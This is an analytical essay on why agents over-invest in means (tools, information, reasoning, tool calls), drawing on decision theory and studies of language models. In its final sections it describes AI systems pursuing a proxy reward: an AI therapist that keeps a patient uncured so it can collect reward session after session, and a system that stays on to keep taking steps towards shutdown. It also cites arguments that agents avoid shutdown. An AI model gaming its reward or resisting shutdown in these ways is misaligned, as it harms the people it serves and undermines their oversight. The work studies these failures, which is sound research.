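Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, add that a means is limited by the agent's other means as well as by its end. They imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has to go out to get cocoa powder. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the oven melts just after the baker finds the cocoa, or if the eggs break in the rush to the shop, there will be no cake. Getting cocoa therefore comes with implicit constraints against spoiling the other things the cake requires.

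Their second example is a restaurant in which every chef wants only the restaurant's long-term success. No chef knows what the customers will order tomorrow, so a chef baking a cake should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that might be needed for other dishes. Clean plates, empty counters and money are useful for nearly everything in the restaurant. A chef whose final goal was the cake might seize as many of them as possible, but one who wants the cake only for the restaurant's sake should leave them available to others, and should clear a counter when that is easy. The more purposes a resource is useful for, the more plans a chef obstructs by hoarding it. People who argue from instrumental convergence usually emphasise how useful such resources are to the agent that acquires them, and leave out how hoarding them obstructs other plans.

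Interfering with other plans sets an agent back only where those plans serve the same end. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the chef might be happy to inconvenience a taxi driver in another city. They suggest building an AI with no final goal, which would only avoid obstructing subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose. They hope that it would be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it or shut it down. A commenter predicted that such an agent would instead turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that it would do so only as far as this did not interfere with other subgoals. The exchange shows that the impossibility claim depends heavily on the agent having an end. An agent with an end can stop making batteries when another would no longer serve that end well enough to be worth making, whereas a rule against interference only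 limits where the batteries may go.

Constraints of this kind also cannot replace comparing whole plans. Another commenter pointed out that a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which stops every chef from cooking for a while but lets the restaurant serve more people later. A rule against obstructing other chefs would forbid this investment in capacity even when it was best for the restaurant.

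A third commenter suggested that an agent too limited to plan every robot's movements together could give each resource an internal price and adjust the prices as it looked for improvements. A couch taking up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres would be charged a thousandth of the upkeep. This is another form of the resource balance principle, and the price of 3 boxes an hour is a simple case. It makes hoarding visible because an idle stockpile runs up charges every day. Other contributors noted that suitable prices may not exist if the value of one thing depends on how many others are in use, as with social networks. The press in the workshop raises a similar problem, since no single hour of work on it is worthwhile on its own.

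### Free information and information at a price

Knowledge seems to be the easiest form of capacity to justify without limit, because finding out more apparently does no harm. The statistician I. J. Good partly supported this in 1967 by proving that the expected utility of deciding after receiving free information is never lower than that of deciding without it. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

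In the workshop example, suppose the machine doesn't know whether its tools will work. There is a 50% chance that they all work, in which case each hour of toolmaking adds a tenth of a box to the hourly rate, and a 50% chance that they add nothing. The machine has to make all its tools before production starts, and can't tell until then whether they work. On average, an hour of toolmaking adds a twentieth of a box to the hourly rate, as before, so the best plan is still to spend 40 hours on tools. The machine then makes 300 boxes if the tools work and 60 if they don't, which averages 180.

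Suppose someone offers to tell the machine in advance, for free, whether the tools will work. If they will, it should spend 45 hours on them and make 302.5 boxes. If they won't, it should make no tools and produce 100 boxes. The average is 201.25, so the information is worth 21.25 boxes.

Good's proof generalises this. Without the information, the agent has to choose one plan for all cases, so the most it can expect is the highest average that any single plan achieves. With the information, it can choose the best plan for each case, so it expects the average of those highest values. Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Tarsney (2025) gives a more intuitive reason in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* An agent that receives free information can ignore it and do whatever it would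 have done otherwise, so it never loses an option. The expected gain is positive if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. Otherwise it is zero, and an agent that collects the information for free has not over-invested, since declining it would have been no better.

The information need not be perfect. If it comes from a test that is right 90% of the time, the machine should spend about 44 hours on tools after a good result and none after a bad one. It can then expect 188.9 boxes, which makes the test worth 8.9 boxes, compared with 21.25 for a perfect test. In 5% of cases the test wrongly indicates that the tools won't work, and the machine makes 100 boxes when it would have made 300 without the test. Using the test is still the right decision given what the machine knows beforehand. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended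 the theorem to cases where the agent learns nothing for certain and an observation only shifts its probabilities, as a glimpse in poor light might.

Almost all real information takes resources to obtain, if only time. Suppose the machine can run a perfect test itself, using hours that it could have spent on tools or production. A six-hour test leaves 94 hours and an expected output of 182.2 boxes, more than the 180 it can expect without testing. A seven-hour test leaves 93 hours and an expected output of 179.1, so the machine should not run it. The theorem therefore does not justify investigating for ever. Wheeler describes a similar received view among Bayesians, that once an agent recognises that learning uses resources, it has to balance the quality of its choice against the resources used to make it.

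On that view, every apparent exception to the theorem is a case where getting the information has a hidden downside. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel and make the biography the better choice, so it is rational to refuse the information even if it is free.

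Other cases are harder to explain in this way. In one of Schwarz's examples, you have to choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You think the two are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box and can expect $1. If you do look, you will conclude that she expected it and take the black box, which by your current estimate is worth only 50 cents on average. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by its expected effects, you should not look, even though looking costs nothing and the weather is irrelevant.

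Such examples restrict Good's theorem, but they do not count against the impossibility claim. An agent that refuses free information because it expects to do worse with it is still maximising expected utility. The theorem explains why an ideal maximiser usually values knowledge, but how much it should acquire depends on the numbers in each case.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

An obvious objection is that all of this follows from the definition of an ideal maximiser, since an agent that always takes the best option never takes a worse one. Gallow has raised a similar objection to the claim that power is instrumentally valuable. He argues that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, the claim is tautological and therefore uninteresting.

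In one definition from Tarsney's reply to Gallow, an agent gains power when it keeps every option it had and acquires others. It is easy to prove that agents tend to prefer more power in this sense. A less obvious consequence is that if a new position improves on whatever the agent could achieve before, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. In the original workshop, where the tools were certain to work, they raised output from 100 boxes to 180. If using them carried a risk of a fire that would destroy everything before production began, the machine should accept any risk below 4 in 9, or about 44%, and refuse any higher one. Tarsney admits that the conditions for his results rarely hold exactly, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. But he points out that Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never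 free.

The claim that an ideal maximiser cannot over-invest is, at its core, true by definition, and its defenders should say so. It doesn't show whether any particular machine is an ideal maximiser. It is useful because it depends on four conditions, and an agent that over-invests by its own standard must violate at least one of them.

- *Utility counts only the end.* If the agent also values tools for their own sake, they are part of its end, and the amount that is best for the agent may be too much for making boxes. Someone assessing a plan can make a related mistake. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that adding up instrumental values may count the same value twice. In the workshop, tools are responsible for 120 of the 180 boxes, since 60 hours without tools would have produced only 60. Crediting the plan with 180 for the boxes and another 120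 for the tools would make toolmaking look better than it is.
- *Evaluation is free.* An agent that pays for its calculations may have to stop before it has found the best plan, and act on an estimate that is too high.
- *A best plan exists.* The workshop closes after 100 hours, so there is a best time to stop making tools. If every plan has a better alternative, as in the paperclip puzzle, the agent has no best option to take.
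- *Later choices follow the plan.* Tarsney assumes that agents are certain to keep the same utilities and to go on maximising, and Skyrms notes that Good's proof requires something similar. He imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly from an experiment and then chooses the worst act available.

The last condition matters because preparation helps only through later decisions. Suppose the machine plans to make tools for 40 hours but doesn't stop until the 90th. It ends up with 55 boxes, when it could have made 100 without any tools. If it could foresee this, it should start making boxes at once. It could also look for a way to bind itself, as Ulysses did before his ship passed the sirens. Skyrms uses Ulysses as an example of someone who expects his future beliefs to be distorted and so makes sure he can't act on them.

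The proof does not require accurate beliefs, because it compares plans using the agent's own probabilities, whether or not they match the world. Suppose the machine is certain that each hour of toolmaking will add a tenth of a box to its hourly rate, when in fact the tools do nothing. It spends 45 hours on them, expecting 302.5 boxes, and ends up with 55 when it could have had 100. The machine has severely over-invested by the true probabilities, but not by its own ex ante standard. The definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not require accurate beliefs either, since it evaluates actions within a specified model of the environment, which may be wrong.

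The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes between whether an agent's attitudes fit together and whether the agent has reason to hold them. The machine's plan fits its goal and beliefs perfectly, which is all an ideal maximiser needs, but the machine has no good reason to spend 45 hours on tools that don't work.

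## Limited computation and noisy estimates

The simplest argument for the diagnosis claim about persistent over-investment concerns bounded agents. An agent that can't calculate exactly what its options are worth has to estimate, and if it picks the option with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It occurs even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero.

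### Why the best-looking option disappoints

In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so an agent that picks that option and believes the estimate will, on average, be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The errors cancel out over all the options, but an agent that picks the highest estimate is more likely to pick an option whose value the analyst overestimated.

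The effect is weaker when some options are clearly better than others, but it fades slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, calculate that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. With a gap of two standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of an error in the simulation.

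Suppose an agent can work directly on its end, which is worth 1 for certain, or invest in one of ten tools. The tools' true net values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so only about one tool in 44 is worth more than 1. The agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, which gives each tool a 19% chance of an estimate above 1. An agent that takes its estimates at face value picks a tool whenever at least one of the ten estimates is above 1, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.814¹⁰, or about 87%.

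On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 1.7, but the true value of that tool is only about 0.34. The agent averages about 0.45 overall, including the occasions when it works directly, but it could have had 1 every time by always working directly, without estimating anything.

Whether the agent has over-invested by its own ex ante standard depends on what it knows. If it knows how much the tools vary and how noisy its estimates are, its information implies that the tool is worth about 0.34. An ideal maximiser would have drawn that conclusion, and the agent has over-invested by its own standard because it didn't. If the agent has no idea that its estimates are noisy, it has over-invested only under the true probabilities.

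### Correcting the estimates

A Bayesian agent combines each estimate with what it already believed about tools of that kind. In the example, the true values have a variance of 0.5² = 0.25 and the errors a variance of 1² = 1. Real differences between tools therefore account for 0.25 / 1.25, or a fifth, of the variance in the estimates, so the agent should multiply each estimate by 0.2. An estimate of 1.7 becomes 0.34, which is the average true value of tools with that estimate.

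After this correction, a tool looks better than direct work only if its original estimate was above 5. That happens about once in 26,000 choices, so the agent nearly always works directly. In about 21% of choices, at least one of the ten tools is actually worth more than 1, but the estimates are too noisy to show which one. The agent then under-invests ex post, even though it chose correctly given what it knew.

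Multiplying every estimate by 0.2 leaves the ranking of tools unchanged, but it affects the agent's choice between tools and direct work, because direct work has a known value and needs no correction. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but the commenter added large random errors to their labels, giving 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these labels are higher than 50, even though those boxes all hold fewer coins than the reliable one.

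The size of the problem depends on the number of options and the amount of noise. In the table, direct work is worth 1 and the tools' true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, as before.

| Number of tools | Standard deviation of errors | Chance that a face-value agent picks a tool | Average of the highest estimate | Average true value of that tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19% | 0 | 0 |
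| 10 | 0.5 | 56% | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 87% | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 2 | 98% | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1 | nearly 100% | 2.80 | 0.56 |

When its estimates are noisier, the agent picks a tool more often, and the tool it picks is worse. Giving it more tools to choose from leads it to a somewhat better one, but the gap between the tool's estimated and true value grows, and the tool is still worth much less than direct work.

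The curse favours means over ends only when the agent has more means than ends to consider, or knows less about the means. This is probably common, because an agent usually has experience of its direct work but has never tried many of the ways it could prepare. But an agent with one familiar tool and ten untested ways of working directly would make the opposite mistake and under-invest in the tool.

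The agent also needs to know how strongly to correct. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. With this method, the agent can use the estimates themselves to learn how much the true values vary. If the estimates have a variance of 1.25 and the agent knows that errors contribute 1, it can attribute the remaining 0.25 to real differences. Ten estimates would give only a very rough figure for this variance, so the agent needs experience of many similar choices. Some commenters on the LessWrong post objected that it is often unclear which prior beliefs to use, and an agent with the wrong ones can still over-invest after correcting.

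If the correction is right, picking the tool with the highest corrected estimate leads to no disappointment on average, because each corrected figure is already the average true value of tools with the same original estimate. Another commenter objected that corrected estimates are just new estimates, so the agent faces the same problem again, but this is true only if the correction is wrong.

An agent that kept records could find the correction without knowing any statistics. Over many choices, it would see that its tools were worth about a fifth of what it had estimated, and it could start dividing its estimates by five. Noise therefore explains occasional over-investment better than persistent over-investment. For the mistake to persist, the agent must also fail to learn from its results, perhaps because they arrive too late or because each choice is too different from the last.

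### Thinking as an investment

An agent that doubts an estimate can often improve it by thinking for longer. Thinking is itself an investment, useful only if it leads to better choices. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits Russell and Wefald (1991) with defining the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing a computation and continuing in the best way afterwards, minus the disutility of computing. According to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), an agent should therefore stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value.

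Suppose the best-looking of the ten tools has an estimated value of 2. Its corrected value is 0.4, with about a 9% chance that the tool is really worth more than 1. A long calculation would reveal the exact value. In 91% of cases the agent would then work directly, as it would have done anyway. In the other 9% it would switch to the tool and gain about 0.2 on average. The calculation therefore has an expected gain of about 0.019, and the agent should run it only if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

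An agent that believed the estimate of 2 would see no reason to check it, and would over-invest in the tool because it had thought too little. But the agent can also think too much. Knowing the exact values of all ten tools would raise its expected result from 1 to only about 1.04, so if the effort of studying them reduced that result by more than 0.04, it would do better to start work immediately.

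The value of reasoning before answering varies greatly between tasks. *ThinkJev* (2026) compared several language models' quick answers with their answers after reasoning, and tested a "gate" that selects which questions to reason about. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.6% to 94.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, but only from 85.0% to 86.4% on BANKING77, a classification task. The gate triggered reasoning on 78.6% of questions in GPQA Diamond, another reasoning benchmark, and on 9.8% of those in CLINC150, another classification task. Its accuracy stayed within a few points of that of always reasoning, so most of the reasoning it skipped would not have changed the answer.

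### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation itself takes computation. An agent that tries to decide exactly how long to think must spend time on that decision, and could then ask how long to spend on it, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, discuss agents that find the best combination of computations and action for each decision. They object that planning the computations also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

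In practice, an agent can stop the regress with an approximation. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), choosing computations optimally is intractable, but planning them to some extent can be better than not planning them at all. A "myopic" method considers only the immediate benefit of the next computation. It has outperformed planning without any such control, but it shares the weakness of the workshop machine that considered only the next hour's work on a press. If two calculations are useful only together, a myopic agent may never begin the first.

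Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which program is best instead of which action or computation is best. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for the same machine has higher expected utility in the environments the machine will face. The program doesn't have to justify each step while it runs. They contrast such a program with a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They also show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as the example.

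A bounded-optimal program can regularly over-invest. Suppose 30% of a machine's tasks require a tool. Calling the tool reduces utility by 1, failing a task that requires it reduces utility by 10, and checking whether a task requires it reduces utility by 0.8. A program that never calls the tool loses 3 per task on average. A program that always checks first, and calls the tool only when needed, loses 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A program that calls the tool every time without checking loses 1, so it is the best of the three, although 70% of its calls are unnecessary. If checking reduced utility by 0.1 instead, checking first would be best, with an average loss of 0.4.

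The word "bounded" in the diagnosis claim therefore covers two different cases. An agent may over-invest because its program is poor, in which case someone could improve the program without changing the hardware. Or the program may be the best its hardware can run, and it makes some unnecessary calls because it avoids checking whether each one is needed. An observer who saw only the calls could not tell which case applied.

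### Language models that reason too long

Language models are bounded agents that researchers can test directly. Many recent ones write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to reason too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

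Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built simple tasks with misleading details to find out when longer reasoning does harm (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, included up to five irrelevant statements about such things as probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. In some trials, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In others, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

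When Claude Opus 4 reasoned very little, it answered nearly 100% of these questions correctly, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and it improved with longer reasoning when the distractors were computer code and the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. In another task, where models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led Opus 4 to give less weight to hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students' grades largely corrected this.

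The result for Opus 4 is more convincing than the one for R1, because Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. R1's accuracy fell only when the model chose how long to reason, so it may have reasoned for longer because it was already failing to solve the problem. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out such failures, and longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

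Even so, these failures are better evidence of a bounded agent than the length of the reasoning alone is. An ideal maximiser that wanted only to answer correctly could not become less accurate through free extra thinking, because it could ignore any thoughts that didn't help, as it could with free information. A model whose accuracy falls when it thinks for longer is therefore handling its own reasoning badly.

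Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use "overthinking" differently, to mean relying on internal reasoning when a model should be testing its ideas. They had 19 models try to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Another model, which was not shown whether the attempts had succeeded, scored each one from 0 to 10 for overthinking. The reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer problems. An agent that plans at length without running a test has over-invested in thought at the expense of gathering information from its environment.

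Longer reasoning did not always mean more overthinking in this sense. OpenAI's o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.8 on its low-effort setting and 2.4 on its high-effort setting. High effort also fixed more problems, 29.1% compared with 21.0%, but it cost $1,400 instead of $400. The researchers then ran the low-effort version twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which fixed 27.3% for $800. Choosing from three runs in the same way fixed 30.3% for $1,200. The difference between 30.3% and 29.1% is too small to mean much, but the comparison suggests that several short attempts could achieve about the same result as one long attempt for less money.

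More recently, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also reports substantial overthinking in all six models it tested, including GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen3 models. All six are open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) from 2025, so these results don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 also overthink.

Researchers can easily exaggerate the problem by judging with hindsight. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures how much reasoning a model needs before it first reaches a correct answer, then examines what happens if it continues. This is a good way to find harmful reasoning, but the model has no answer key to check against. If it reaches a correct answer but assigns it only a 60% chance of being right, checking may be the best decision given the information available at the time, even though the check turns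 out to be unnecessary.

Models also abandon promising ideas too early, which researchers call *underthinking*. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes experiments by Wang and colleagues on difficult problems, including competition mathematics. Incorrect answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought. A model can therefore reason for too long in total but too briefly about each idea. Someone who looked only at token counts would diagnose over-investment, and cutting the reasoning short might make the underthinking worse.

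### Unnecessary tool calls

Many language models can call external tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *tool overuse rate* as the share of all questions on which it uses a tool but could have answered correctly without one. For example, a model that can answer 80% of the questions unaided and calls a tool on 65% of those has an overuse rate of 52%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the paper reports a rate of over 50% for Llama-3.1-8B.

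They also gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 of these problems that required no tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still ran code 7 times and used the file system 35 times, sometimes to save results unnecessarily. AgentGPT used its code tool 16 times. Both took about ten times as long as a GPT model working alone. Training could reduce this overuse. When Qian and colleagues trained models on examples that explained why each step did or didn't need a tool, tool use fell by 24% and performance rose by more than 37%.

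Newer models also overuse tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models try each GSM8K question eight times without tools. They classified a question as simple for a model if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts, and as complex otherwise. Then they let the models decide whether to use tools. The table shows results for four of the models, including the average number of tool calls per question.

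| Model | Simple: accuracy without and with tools | Simple: calls | Complex: accuracy without and with tools | Complex: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3%, 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2%, 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0%, 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9%, 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0%, 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4%, 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.3%, 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0%, 20.1% | 1.26 |

Gemini 3 Pro used tools about equally often on simple and complex questions, although they made it less accurate on the simple ones and much more accurate on the complex ones. GPT-5.2 rarely used tools on either. Claude Haiku 4.5 used them less often on complex questions, where they helped it most, which looks more like under-investment.

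The method may exaggerate these differences slightly, for the same reason that the best-looking tool turns out worse than expected. If the researchers used the same eight attempts to classify the questions and to measure the model's accuracy without tools, some questions counted as simple only because the model was lucky, and its accuracy on them would have fallen on a second try even without tools. But this can't explain much of an 11-point fall on simple questions, 98% of which the model had answered correctly, or a rise from 12% to 63% on complex ones.

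Zeng and colleagues also measured how well a model could answer each question without tools by collecting 1,024 answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time unaided. It often called no tool on questions it almost never answered correctly, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers conclude that models estimate their own knowledge inaccurately. An agent with this flaw over-invests in tools on some questions and under-invests on others, rather than favouring tools in general.

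An agent can make unnecessary tool calls without over-investing by its own standard. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the default prompt contained no instruction to avoid unnecessary calls. Under that prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864. The fees and delays matter to the person who pays for the system, but reducing them does nothing for a model that aims only at correct answers. With a prompt that described tools as expensive and included an instruction to use them sparingly, most models became less accurate. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell about 2.5 times as much per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

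Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity just before it starts to answer, to predict whether it needs a tool. Given one task that requires a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier scores the first higher between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model, and it adds less than a millisecond. Using it to steer the models' decisions reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. This is strong evidence that the models were not bounded-optimal for anyone who would accept that loss of accuracy to save that many calls, since a better program could run on the same hardware with almost no extra computation.

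Limited computation can't be the whole explanation for unnecessary tool calls, because changing a model's reward can reduce them without giving it more computing power. Zeng and colleagues found that when training rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its rounds of tool calls gradually increased by 65%. When the reward also took efficiency into account, tool calls fell by 66.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% for one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy.

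## Rewards that pay for the means

An agent whose reward counts means as well as ends can over-invest by its designer's standard without making a mistake. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward. A *reward function* determines the reward by assigning a number to each situation the program can be in. Designers often reward useful steps along the way, because a program that gets nothing until it finishes a long task may hardly ever finish one, and so has little to learn from. But if the program can repeat those steps, it may collect more reward by repeating them than by finishing the task.

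Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small reward for the means can have this effect. They distinguish the true reward function, which expresses what people want for its own sake, from the *proxy*, the reward function the agent tries to maximise.

### A workshop that never fills an order

Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a terminal state with a large reward, *M*. At each step in the common state, an agent that tries to leave has only a small chance, ε, of reaching the instrumental state. From there it can go straight to the terminal state or stay as long as it likes. After the terminal state it always returns to the common state.

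The states could represent a workshop, with each step lasting a day. The workshop waits for an order in the common state, makes the tools for an order in the instrumental state, and fills the order in the terminal state. In this example, an order earns 20, a day of toolmaking costs 1, and there is a 1% chance of an order arriving each day, so *M* = 20 and ε = 0.01.

The best policy is to accept every order, spend one day on tools and then fill the order. The workshop waits 100 days on average for an order, so a full cycle takes 102 days and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a day. In general, the best average is ε(*M* − 1) / (1 + 2ε). A workshop that turned every order away would earn 0. The worst policy is to accept an order and then make tools for ever, which loses 1 a day.

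Suppose the proxy gives the agent a reward of 1 for each day of toolmaking instead of −1, and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, filling orders earns 21 every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while making tools forever earns 1 a day. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore never fill an order. Its true reward is −1 a day, so its owner would be better off if it did nothing.

The proxy still gives 20 times as much for filling an order as for a day of toolmaking. It goes wrong because the agent can make tools every day but can fill an order only about once in 102 days. Any proxy reward above 0.198 for toolmaking, about a hundredth of the reward for an order, keeps the agent in the instrumental state.

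### Mixing reward with value

A designer might give toolmaking a positive reward because it is a sign of reward to come. A workshop that is making tools is about to earn 20, whereas one that is waiting may not earn anything for months. Toolmaking therefore has a higher *value*, which in reinforcement learning means the reward an agent can expect from a state onwards if it acts optimally. Marklund and colleagues measure value relative to the best long-run average, so that the total stays finite when the process never ends.

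In the workshop, toolmaking has a value 18.6 higher than waiting, because it saves an average wait of 100 days, each worth 0.186. Filling an order has a value 19.8 higher than waiting. The true rewards for toolmaking and filling an order differ by 21, but their values differ by only 1.2. Someone who judged states by their value would think toolmaking was nearly as good as filling an order.

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ *conflates* the true reward *r* with the value *V* if

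*c*r̂ + *k* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

for some positive number *c*, some number *k*, and some β that is greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The constants *c* and *k* are there because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value. Toolmaking then gets −0.9 + 1.86 = 0.96 and filling an order gets 19.98, compared with 0 for waiting, which is almost exactly the faulty proxy above.

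Their Theorem 1 states that even slight conflation can lead to the worst possible result. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof requires *M* to be greater than 9/β² and ε to be less than β/3, so for β = 0.1 it covers only cases where an order earns more than 900. The problem also occurs well outside these limits. In the workshop, a degree of conflation just above 0.06 is enough to cause it. The table gives the same calculation for other workshops.

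| Reward for an order (*M*) | Daily chance of an order (ε) | Best true average per day | Degree of conflation above which endless toolmaking is best by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

When orders are frequent, the agent stops filling them only if the proxy is mostly value. When orders are rare, the limit is roughly 1/*M* + ε. A more lucrative order makes the agent easier to mislead, because it raises the value of toolmaking while the cost of a day's toolmaking stays at 1.

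### Learning the mixture from people's choices

Many developers have a program learn the reward function from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. In a common method, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which clip in each pair they prefer. The program then looks for rewards that would explain the choices, on the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward.

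People may choose something for reasons other than enjoying it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case but look for healthier ice cream in the second. In Marklund and colleagues' model of how people choose, someone judges a clip of behaviour by the reward in it plus the value of the state it ends in.

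Suppose someone compares two clips of the workshop. Both start with a day of toolmaking, but one continues with more toolmaking and the other with filling the order. Because the clips start in the same state, only the 1.19 difference in value between their final states matters. Under the model, the person prefers the clip with the order about 77% of the time. The program treats the choice as depending on reward alone, so it estimates that the reward for filling an order is only 1.19 higher than the reward for toolmaking, when the true difference is 21. From other comparisons, it estimates that the reward for toolmaking is 18.6 higher than the reward for waiting.

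Theorem 2 generalises this. If every comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function, apart from a constant. This is complete conflation, with β = 1. According to Theorem 3, an agent that maximises such a reward stays in the instrumental state whatever the chance of an order, if *M* exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, the order only has to earn more than about 1.01.

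Unlimited data is a strong assumption. Under the model, someone would prefer waiting to toolmaking only about once in 120 million comparisons, so a realistic set of choices could show that toolmaking was better but not by how much. The theorem also assumes that people know the true value of every state. With longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect the program to learn a combination of reward and value instead of value alone. They state that this also causes severe misalignment, but their theorems on reward learning cover only single steps. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the conflation ought to be weaker, and whether it stays above the limit would depend on the environment.

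### Where to expect the problem

Marklund and colleagues think that two properties of the example make it so sensitive to conflation, and that more realistic environments could share them:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward function learned from therapists' preferences would probably give some reward for a short period of resistance, since it is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, so the AI therapist might collect more reward by having the patient resist for a minute at a time, session after session. The provider would surely notice and correct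 this, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

In another hypothetical case, people want a system to shut itself down. A conflated proxy gives some reward for steps towards shutdown because they are useful for that purpose, so the system has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Bostrom and Omohundro expect agents to avoid shutdown for a different reason, which is that they can't achieve their ends afterwards.

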